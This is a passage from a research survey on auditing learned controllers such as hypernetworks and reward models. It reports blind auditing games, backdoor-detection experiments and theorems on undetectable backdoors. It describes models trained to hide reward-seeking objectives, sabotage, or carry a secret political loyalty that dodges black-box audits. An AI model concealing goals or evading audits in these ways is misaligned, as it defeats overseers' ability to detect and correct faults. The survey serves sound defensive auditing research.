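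The auditor therefore needs a baseline from a clean generator with the same architecture, target and training recipe. One such generator can produce thousands of clean adapters, far more than the four that Lelle had. But those adapters all come from one training run, and Lelle's results at 7B show that differences between runs can be larger than the effect of a backdoor. A reliable baseline would need several clean generators trained with different random seeds, which could be expensive.

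### What many edits from one generator add

An auditor with access to a hypernetwork can request thousands of adapters and compare them, while someone who downloads a single adapter can examine only that one. The auditor could look for outliers, check whether paraphrased requests give similar edits, and study the part that all edits share. Only the shared part has been measured, by Yang, Kang and colleagues. *LatentSkill* (2026) also examines the geometry of generated adapters, to control and combine an agent's skills. Nobody appears to have used any of these comparisons to look for a backdoor in a hypernetwork for language models.

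Unusual edits could reveal a trigger in the request, but if only one request in 1,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of missing it. The auditor would have a better chance of catching it with a large log of real requests, but would still have to separate suspicious edits from those that are unusual because the request was unusual.

Paraphrasing a request should change its edit very little. A large change could come from a trigger in one of the wordings or, more often, from ordinary misgeneralization. The auditor has to allow for the shared part here, because even unrelated requests give SHINE adapters an average cosine of 0.888. Suppose that two paraphrases give a cosine of 0.95. If the shared part accounts for all of the 0.888, the cosine between the parts specific to each request is

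(0.95 − 0.888) / (1 − 0.888) ≈ 0.55

so the two edits agree much less than 0.95 suggests.

A backdoor that the hypernetwork adds to every adapter would produce no outliers and would survive paraphrasing, but it would be in the shared part. The auditor can estimate that part by averaging many edits:

M = (1/n) Σᵢ C(cᵢ)

Averaging 100 edits keeps the part they share at full strength. If the request-specific parts are orthogonal and similar in size, their average has only about a tenth of the norm of any one of them. The average edit, M, is also a single fixed update, so the auditor can apply it to the target and test the result like any other model.

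A clean hypernetwork also has a shared part, so the auditor would have to determine what M does. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found that the strongest singular directions of the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base correspond to newly learned behaviors. They could detect those behaviors by measuring how closely the model's activations aligned with the directions. Applying the same analysis to M might reveal what it does, though a weak backdoor may not be among its strongest directions.

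Comparing many edits should also work for steering vectors, which have a length and a direction but no set of singular values. A learned optimizer's updates are often matrices, but they depend heavily on the gradients, so the auditor would have to give the suspect and trusted optimizers identical inputs. The edits of reward models and guard classifiers have no geometry to examine.

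## How well do auditors find planted faults they know nothing about?

Most detection results so far come from researchers who knew which fault they had planted, or who told the auditor what kind to look for. In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and keeps it secret. Another team investigates the model and writes a report, which the first team grades. The share of planted faults that investigators find measures how well their methods work, but only if some of the models are clean. Few games so far have included clean models, and without them an investigator could score well by suspecting everything.

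### Four teams and one model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) modified Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to create the model for the best-known auditing game. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. They first trained the model on synthetic documents describing these errors, then used example answers and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit 47 of them.

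The other five errors served as a check. The second stage never rewarded the model for exploiting them, but it started to do so anyway, and it also exploited new errors described in a prompt. It had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models favor, which amounts to a planted case of reward-seeking. The researchers also trained it to hide this objective under hostile questioning.

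To succeed, a team had to list more than 90% of the invented errors and explain how the model's beliefs about reward models led to one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem. The times below show how long teams took to discover that the model had learned about the errors.

| Team | Access | Result | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Success | 1.5 | 1.5 |
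| 2 | Weights and training data | Success | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Success | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Failure | Over 14 | Over 70 |

Teams 1 and 2 started as a single team. One member solved the game in 1.5 hours, before most of the others had woken up, so the organizers split the team and let the rest continue. That time is therefore the fastest among several people and probably not typical. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviors. Its members came from outside Anthropic, so access wasn't the only difference between the teams. Marks and colleagues believe that conversation alone could have been enough.

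### What the training data gave away

All three successful teams found the synthetic documents, which made up about 450 of the 4.5 million pretraining texts they received (0.01%). Someone choosing texts at random would have to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one, so the teams needed a way to narrow the search.

Team 1 used a sparse autoencoder. The auditor gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the features that the sentence activated. After almost 200 features, the auditor reached one that responded to reward-model errors. The training texts that activated this feature most were the synthetic documents.

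Team 3 used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. When the answer began with a private plan and the words "I should remember not to mention", the model sometimes brought up reward models or a fictional Oxford study of their errors. The team was about to search the data for these terms when a search for an invented person's name happened to turn up one of the documents.

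Team 1's speed suggests that sparse autoencoders are valuable, but Marks and colleagues later found one of the synthetic documents with a simpler method. They entered Team 1's sentence into a small search model that ranks texts by similarity of meaning, and the document came 20th. That search never used the audited model, so the autoencoder may only have picked up the same surface similarity. When the query was instead an example of the behavior, such as a recipe with misplaced chocolate, text search usually failed, while the autoencoder's features still led to the documents. However, the researchers made these comparisons after the game, when they knew which queries to try.

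### An open copy that resisted questioning

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents. Marks and colleagues had found two ways around their own model's concealment. Their model revealed information about the errors in 11.4% of samples when it continued plain text about an assistant's strange behavior, and in 1.2% when it wrote the user's side of a conversation. For the Llama model, both rates were near zero after concealment training. An automated questioner also got almost no confessions from it, even when the questioner was given the secret.

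Examining the model's internals still turned up a clue. One of the autoencoder's 20 most active features fired when the model exploited an error, for example by recommending a movie for no reason. The autoencoder predated the experiment and had not been trained on the synthetic documents. In the original Llama, however, this feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, so an auditor might well have ignored it. The researchers did not run a game to test this.

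Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got further with the same copy by comparing it with the original Llama. For each possible next token v, they computed

Δ(v) = score in the fine-tuned model − score in the base model

These scores, called logits, determine the probability of each token. The researchers ran both models on ordinary web text and counted how often each token was among those with the largest logit increases. The top tokens included "AI", "chocolate" and "Kotlin", and the full list related to at least a third of the 52 errors. The method required no questioning, but the researchers matched the tokens against a list of errors they already had. A blind auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to test the model on that programming language, but not which habit to look for.

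### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

People can't repeat an audit once they know which behavior was planted, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a language-model agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for it to investigate, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's interests. They planted every behavior in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They also used two kinds of training to conceal the behaviors, one in which the model imitated evasive answers and another that also penalized confessions.

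Before concealment training, models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents confessed on about 51%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger concealment training reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behavior.

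| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain-text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

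The three best tools had a second language model write dozens of varied prompts at a time. Some of the audited models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else, so the user's employer worked like a backdoor trigger. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation. When it had the audited model write user messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on this. This approach let it identify the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker concealment training.

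Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, but 22.2% for those trained on conversations with the stronger kind. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The scoring was also lenient, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The rates provide little evidence about false alarms, because every model had a planted behavior.

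### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by checking whether its output contained enough evidence to identify the behavior. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, which failed in three ways.

It often didn't use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion, the agent never tried it.

Other tools distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model roughly a third as often as it otherwise did. It recognized excessive deference to users more often (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17) but a strong concern for animal welfare less often (37 of 64, compared with 60). Models steered toward honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

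The agent also misread good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025, and newer models may make better use of the same tools. Even so, a tool that produces the right evidence still needs to be tested with the person or agent who will use it.

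### Making a hidden preference louder

Some preferences barely show in a model's text unless someone asks about the right subject. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, amplify them before the audit starts. They attach a short learned prefix α to the base model and train only the prefix, so that the base model imitates the suspect one on 5,000 ordinary instructions:

minimize over α: E[ KL( p_suspect(y | x) ‖ p_base(y | x, α) ) ]

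The prefix is too small to reproduce everything fine-tuning changed. According to the researchers, it therefore learns the most consistent change, the preference, and drops the many small changes that kept the preference out of unrelated answers. The auditor then questions the base model with the prefix attached.

The researchers planted a preference for owls in one copy of Llama-3.2-3B and a preference for the soft drink Fanta in another. They ran Petri 30 times on each version, telling it to look for a preference but not what kind:

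| Version audited | Audits that found owls | Audits that found Fanta |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 37% | 33% |
| Base model with the prefix | 70% | 100% |
| Base model with a LoRA adapter trained the same way | 10% | 47% |
| Full copy trained the same way | 17% | 47% |

The method still worked after further training. The researchers trained an owl model on math problems, which raised its math score from 68.5% to 78.5%, and then amplified it. Petri found the preference in 28 of 30 audits, compared with all 30 before the math training. That earlier result doesn't match the 70% in the main experiment. Results were weaker on Qwen3-4B, where detection rose from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

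The auditor needs the base model and the suspect model's token probabilities. The prefix may also have had an advantage in this test. The researchers planted the preferences by training each model to imitate a copy that had the preference in its prompt, and a prefix affects a model much as a prompt does. Talaei and colleagues expect less amplification for backdoors and other faults planted differently.

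### How repeated audits multiply false alarms

Audits vary from run to run, but Talaei and colleagues warn against repeating them and flagging the model if any run finds something. In about 25% of their audits, the auditor concluded that the model favored nuclear energy, a preference nobody had planted.

If each audit has an independent 25% chance of producing this finding, the chance that at least one of n audits does so is 1 − 0.75ⁿ. The table compares this rule with one that requires at least half of the audits to agree:

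| Number of audits | False alarm if one audit is enough | False alarm if at least half must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 76% | 10% |
| 10 | 94% | 8% |
| 30 | 99.98% | 0.3% |

The stricter rule also misses more real faults. Each audit finds the unamplified owl preference 37% of the time, so with 30 audits the stricter rule would catch it only about 10% of the time. Amplification raises the rate per audit to 70%, and the rule would then catch the preference over 99% of the time. Amplification is therefore useful even though the looser rule would almost certainly have flagged both versions.

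An auditor should also run the same audits on a clean model. If the clean model also appears to favor nuclear energy in a quarter of them, that result is not evidence of a fault in the suspect model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind game with two benign models and three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. A human auditor, using about 2,100 transcripts per model from an automated agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. Coin flips would get all five right 3% of the time. But with only two clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs to hide.

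The agent's own reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations had flagged the sabotage in the other two, but the agent lost this evidence when it averaged over thousands of conversations. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the agent would have caught all three if they had compared the saboteurs with the production version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the two benign models would also have looked bad in that comparison, because fine-tuning had made all five models more erratic. An unmatched control can therefore make an audit look more accurate than it is.

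### A loyalty that conversation did not reveal

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to encourage harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of suitable test conversations and in at most 1% of those about other politicians.

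The researchers tried five ways of questioning the models, including prefilling, with 30 answers for each. They varied how much the auditor knew:

- **The general type of fault, or also the circumstances that activate it.** None of the methods found the loyalty in any model.
- **The politician's name, but not the circumstances.** The best result was 17%, and many methods still found nothing.

Petri did little better. Without the name, it gave trained and untrained models similar scores. When given both the name and the circumstances, it produced loyal-looking behavior in 8 of 20 audits of the smallest trained model, but it also did so in 14 of 20 audits of the same model before training, so the 8 of 20 result is not evidence of detection.

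Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random samples were. When one example in eight was harmful, 5 of the 7 samples with the highest rating were harmful. When one in 32 was harmful, 1 of the 3 samples with the highest rating was. The numbers are small, but a single such example would give an investigator a reason to look further. The synthetic documents in the game by Marks and colleagues were far too rare to find with a sample of that size.

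### From chat models to controllers

All of these experiments audited chat models. A reward model returns a number and a hypernetwork returns weights, so an auditor can't interview them, prefill their answers or have them write a user's messages. The auditor can still search their training data and inspect their internals. Nobody appears to have run a blind auditing game on a learned controller, so any estimate of how well these methods would work on one is an inference from chat models.

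Training data would probably help auditors of controllers less than it helped the three successful teams. The documents those teams had stated the fault in plain English, whereas a reward model's preference for confident answers may show up only as a pattern across thousands of ratings. In AuditBench, behaviors planted through examples were harder to find than those planted through descriptions, and controllers learn mostly from examples. On the other hand, a chat model can be trained to deny its fault, and there is no obvious way to do the same with a model that only returns a number.

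Comparisons with a base model may carry over better, especially to hypernetworks. The unedited target is an exact baseline for every edit, so an auditor could compare token scores with and without the edit, or amplify the difference with a prefix. The auditor could also interview the edited target, though it may have no information about the hypernetwork that changed it. A backdoor triggered by the request would still show only in edits made from requests that contain the trigger. Reward models often start out as language models too, but they output a single score instead of token scores, so the auditor would have to compare activations.

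The missing experiment is a blind auditing game with perhaps 60 hypernetworks or reward models, half with planted faults and half matched clean controls. The auditors would not know how many were faulty or what kinds of fault to expect. The organizers would randomly assign auditors to teams that receive the controllers' outputs alone, the outputs and weights, or the outputs, weights and training data, so that differences in success would reflect access and not who was on each team. Existing studies have some of these elements. ToxScreen has clean controls, but its searcher is told which behavior to look for. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted biases in a reward model, but used them to test only the first step of their search. Even if auditors raised no false alarms on the 30 clean controllers, their false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%.

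## What can an audit not rule out?

Even an excellent audit tests a limited number of inputs. If a fault appears on a fraction p of inputs and the auditor draws n of them at random, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a controller makes a wrong edit on one in 100,000 requests, an audit of 10,000 randomly sampled requests has about a 9.5% chance of including at least one wrong edit. The same controller would make about ten wrong edits a day if it handled a million requests daily.

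Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 tests and finds no faults. The largest fault rate p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time solves (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3 in 10,000. In general, n clean tests give an upper bound of about 3/n, so lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean tests.

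This calculation assumes that the fault appears every time an input that can trigger it is tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some queries, harmful outputs appear only after 10,000 or more samples. An auditor who runs each edited target once per prompt could therefore test a prompt that can trigger the fault and still miss it.

Importance sampling can do better than plain sampling by testing more of the inputs likely to cause a failure and then correcting for this. If a risky kind of input is 1,000 times as common in the test as in real use, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applies such methods to small language models. But the auditor needs some clue about which inputs are risky, and may have none if the failure depends on a secret trigger.

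The 3/n bound also doesn't limit how often an attacker with a secret trigger succeeds, because it applies to inputs drawn from the test distribution and the attacker chooses the input. Suppose the trigger is five specific tokens in order, from a vocabulary of 128,000. A random five-token string has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ of matching it, but an attacker who knows the trigger can include it in every input. An auditor could therefore correctly certify a fault rate below 0.0003 for a guard that lets through everything the attacker sends.

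### Backdoors that no efficient audit can find

Even a better search may not find a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, proves that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no algorithm with a feasible running time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one much better than by guessing.

The first theorem concerns an auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs. It assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under this assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that this auditor can't distinguish from the original.

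The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model behaves differently only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To find such an input, an auditor without the key would have to forge a signature, which is assumed to be infeasible. Reading the weights might reveal that the model checks signatures, but the auditor still couldn't produce an input that sets off the backdoor.

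The second theorem holds even when the auditor has all the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. These models have one hidden layer, whose weights are random and never change during training. The planter replaces those weights with numbers that look equally random but contain a hidden pattern. Any efficient test for the pattern could be used to solve problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, that cryptographers believe are intractable. A similar result for another type of one-layer network assumes that it is hard to find a sparse signal in noisy data. These backdoors are easier to copy, because anyone who sees a triggered input can work out how to trigger others.

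*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that the second theorem requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pretrained models don't have. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers many more models by also assuming indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. But its theorem assumes that honest developers scramble their models too, and this obfuscation is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the 2022 approach to modern image networks.

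*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for deep networks that meet three conditions: the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers can't greatly stretch or shrink distances, and the inputs are whole numbers. Whoever plants the backdoor can make a large change to any input while barely changing the output. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly tell whether someone had planted it. The auditor could find pairs of very different inputs that give nearly the same output, but networks without a backdoor contain such pairs too.

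Bogdanov and colleagues also criticize the lattice-based backdoor from 2022. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more strongly than the planter's inputs do, so the key is less of an advantage than it seems.

### Checking one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the auditor an easier task, which is to decide whether one particular input is the trigger. They describe it as a game:

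1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a function f* that differs from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The auditor receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The auditor can train several new models on small samples of the suspect model's outputs, have them vote on an input, and flag the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect model. When the fault rate ε is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 outputs has an 82% chance of containing no faulty ones, so most of the new models learn only the clean behavior. Unlike sampling alone, this method works better when faults are rarer.

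With unlimited computing power, the auditor's best chance of winning is about 1 − k·d·ε, but never less than one half. Here k is a constant, ε is the fraction of inputs the fault affects, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of this type can label in every possible way. For a network with a billion weights, d is probably at least a billion, so the guarantee would cover only faults that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

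An auditor with limited computing power can defend any efficiently learnable class of functions. But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defense exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits. The game also requires the trigger to be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, f and f* would be interchangeable and no defense would work. Real attackers often can choose their triggers.

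### Asking how the backdoor got in

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels in the data. If such an attacker succeeds, the training run has learned the trigger rule from labeled examples. An auditor with as many labeled examples could repeat the run and recover the rule. So an attacker can't use labels to plant a rule that no efficient procedure can learn. The argument extends to poisoned preference data that reach the target through a reward model, but not to insiders who edit weights or choose the random numbers used in training.

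Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving attacker and auditor equal numbers of examples. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule was hard to learn, both were about 50% accurate, which is chance.

An auditor of an unfamiliar controller has no labeled triggers to learn from. Kaneko also generated examples with an existing search method, which worked when the trigger combined up to eight strings but mostly failed at ten. The search required knowing what output the backdoor produced.

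### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) skip detection in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They compare their approach to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts three-digit numbers, keeping only the last three digits of each result, but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants 417 + 325 picks a random number, say 650, and has the program compute 417 + 650 = 067 and 325 − 650 = 675, then 067 + 675 = 742. The user never enters 417 + 325 itself, so a fault planted on that input has no effect. Each attempt fails at most 39% of the time, and the majority answer from 101 attempts is wrong about 1% of the time.

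Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for machine-learning models when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain simple yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. The suspect model only needs to be accurate on average, which a user can check. The results hold even if the attacker chooses the input, which the game by Christiano and colleagues doesn't allow. But the method requires the task to have a simple mathematical form, and nobody has shown that human preferences or useful adapters have one. Developers who knew of such a form probably wouldn't need a large network.

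### Do the theorems reach controllers?

The query-access theorem applies directly to guard classifiers. It probably extends to reward models and hypernetworks, because the argument doesn't depend on the kind of output. A model that detects a signature could return any score or adapter in place of the usual one. If the theorem does extend to these models, an auditor who can only request edits can't rule out a backdoor, however many edits they examine. The theorem fits learned optimizers less naturally, because an attacker would have to get an exact pattern into the gradients.

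The theorems about visible weights are harder to apply because reward models and guards usually start as pretrained language models, and the hypernetworks discussed above have no fixed random first layer. The result by Bogdanov and colleagues comes closest to applying, since it covers models that output vectors. If a hypernetwork met its conditions, the planter could change a request substantially and still get almost the same adapter.

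The replies also need adapting. Christiano and colleagues prove their theorems only for yes-or-no outputs, though they show how to extend their definition to numerical outputs by requiring that f* be close to f on average but differ from it by at least 1 on the trigger. Kaneko's argument requires an efficient test of whether the backdoor fired. Testing this is easy for a guard that answers "safe", but much harder for an adapter whose effect appears only in the target's behavior.

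Guards face a related limit even if nobody has tampered with them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that there are computational barriers to filtering harmful prompts and outputs from outside the model.

### Could honest training produce such a fault?

Honest training is unlikely to produce a cryptographic backdoor. The honest networks studied by Bogdanov and colleagues contain pairs of inputs that no efficient algorithm can find, but this means nobody can exploit the fault, and ordinary use will almost never hit it by chance.

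A fault that is merely hard to read is a more realistic worry. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates only when it recognizes that it is in training. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in an informal sense. They also doubt that their voting defense would help, because the new models might learn the same fault. However, developers would have the complete training record, which an auditor of a planted backdoor often lacks.

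Training produces faults that behave like triggers even when nobody plants them, such as the guard that blocked almost everything after one instruction was translated into Turkish. An auditor can find these faults with ordinary tests if the tests include the inputs that set them off.

### When the auditor is also a model

Many of the auditors described so far are language models, which can have faults of their own. A second model used to audit them can have faults too. An audit is most likely to miss a problem when the auditor makes the same mistakes as the judge that trained the controller.

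Let p₁ be the share of bad edits that the judge accepts, p₂ the share that the auditor accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gives the share that both accept:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If each accepts 10% of bad edits, the results are:

| Correlation | Bad edits both accept | Share of the judge's misses that the auditor catches |
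|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

All four auditors would look equally accurate if tested alone. The last column matters most, because a controller trained on the judge's scores will tend to make the bad edits that the judge misses.

Adding auditors helps less when their errors are correlated. A panel of n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ provides about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. At ρ = 0.5, that is less than two, however large the panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

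### Is a different model family enough?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, which suggests using an auditor from another company. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps, using classifiers that read 15 open-weight models' activations to judge whether claims were true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

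Strong models may share errors because they are strong. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that were 91% to 93% accurate. These judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, while the correlation between the errors of frontier judges and small open-weight ones was only 0.07.

A weaker auditor can miss fewer of the judge's errors than a stronger one if its own errors are less correlated with the judge's. Suppose the judge is wrong 8% of the time. If a second frontier model has the same error rate and its errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the judge's, both will be wrong in about 4.8% of cases. If an open-weight model is wrong 34% of the time but the correlation is 0.07, it and the judge will both be wrong in about 3.6% of cases. However, the open-weight model will also be wrong in about 33% of the cases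 where the judge was right, compared with about 3.5% for the frontier model, so someone would have to sort through many more false alarms.

Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They show two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. An auditor could ask two judges whether an edited answer is better than the unedited one, and then whether it is worse. This test misses consistent errors, so finding no contradictions is weak evidence that the judges are independent.

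### What can end the regress

An independent auditor helps only if it makes different errors, which someone has to measure on cases with known answers. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses a model from reliability engineering in which some faults escape every reviewer with the same weakness. If reviewers each miss 10% of faults and are as correlated as the nine judges, up to 4.6% of all faults could escape every one of them. At that limit, two reviewers would together miss about 4.9%, and adding a hundred more couldn't bring the figure below 4.6%. Two fully independent reviewers would miss 1%, although even reviewers with nothing in common tend to miss the same hard cases.

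Simplifying the auditor isn't enough by itself. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a cheaper kind of judge made many of the same errors as language models. Simplicity helps when a person can check the whole auditor. A short program that rejects any adapter above a certain norm has no learned parts, so it can't have picked up a judge's preferences. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that such a program can still receive faulty data or reflect its author's misunderstanding of the requirements. It also checks only what its author thought to check, so it would accept a harmful adapter whose norm is below the limit.

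A proof can cover every input, including any that contain a secret trigger. Suppose the last step of a controller shortens any steering vector longer than B to length B. A short proof can show that no context produces a longer vector, whatever the rest of the controller has learned. If a model writes a longer proof, a small program can check each step, so people don't have to trust the model. They still have to trust the checker and decide what to prove. They can write "no vector is longer than B" as a formula, but nobody knows how to do the same for "every edit does what the user wanted".

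A developer could also prove that a controller was trained as specified. The second backdoor in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* changes only the random numbers used in training, so the proof would have to cover those too, or the customer would have to supply them. Even with such a proof, the specification itself could be bad. For example, a reward model trained exactly as promised on ratings that favor confident bluffing would still score confident bluffing highly.

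## How can a controller be checked before release and while it runs?

No audit can rule out every fault, so developers need to test a controller before release and limit the damage from faults the tests miss. How much an auditor can learn from the tests depends largely on what the developers provide.

### What the auditor needs

With access to the weights, an auditor can inspect activations and run as many tests as the budget allows. The auditor can also compute a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint of the file, to check later that the deployed controller is the one that passed the tests.

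The training data and saved versions from earlier in training can help show where a fault came from. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. For a reward model, the auditor should also examine the target models it was used to train.

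An auditor can use a log of edits to see what the controller did with real requests, but storing every adapter takes a lot of space. An adapter that changes 128 matrices, with 65,536 numbers for each, is about 17 megabytes, so 100,000 adapters a day would fill 1.7 terabytes. A hypernetwork normally computes the same adapter from the same context, apart from rounding, so the log can leave out the adapters and keep only the context, the controller's version and a few statistics such as the norm. The auditor can then regenerate the adapter. The log may still expose private information, because contexts may include users' documents.

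If one supplier poisoned some of the training data, a supposedly clean matched control trained on all of it will have the same backdoor as the controller, so comparing the two won't reveal it. Developers can instead train several controls, each leaving out a different supplier's data. If a fault is missing from only one control, it probably came from the data that control lacked.

Auditors can measure an audit's recall, the share of faults it finds, by planting faults. If they find all 20 planted faults, they can say with 95% confidence that recall is above 86%. If they plant 60 and find them all, that lower bound rises to 95%. These bounds apply only to faults like the planted ones.

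### What access, data and compute each add

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as automated auditors for three tasks: estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, detecting when a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input, and detecting lies told by four open language models. They varied the auditors' access to the audited model's internals, the number of queries, and the size of the auditing network.

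| Task | Access to internals | More queries | Larger auditing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Substituted responses | AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies | First hidden layer adds 0.13 to AUC | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

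Counting a controller's wrong edits is like the first task, where the outputs already contain the answer and more tests help most. The second task is like detecting whether a developer shows auditors edits from a clean controller while giving customers edits from a faulty one. Auditors who saw only the final predictions did no better than chance on the second task, however much data or compute they had.

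In lie detection, access to hidden layers could partly replace data. Auditors reached an AUC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. But auditors with full access and the most data averaged 0.67 on new kinds of lies, compared with 0.99 on the kind they had trained on. Adding data often made them slightly worse on the new kinds.

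None of these experiments audited a controller, but a fault detector for controllers could fail in the same way, so some of the planted faults should be of kinds the auditors did not use when developing their tools.

### A hand-written fallback for learned optimizers

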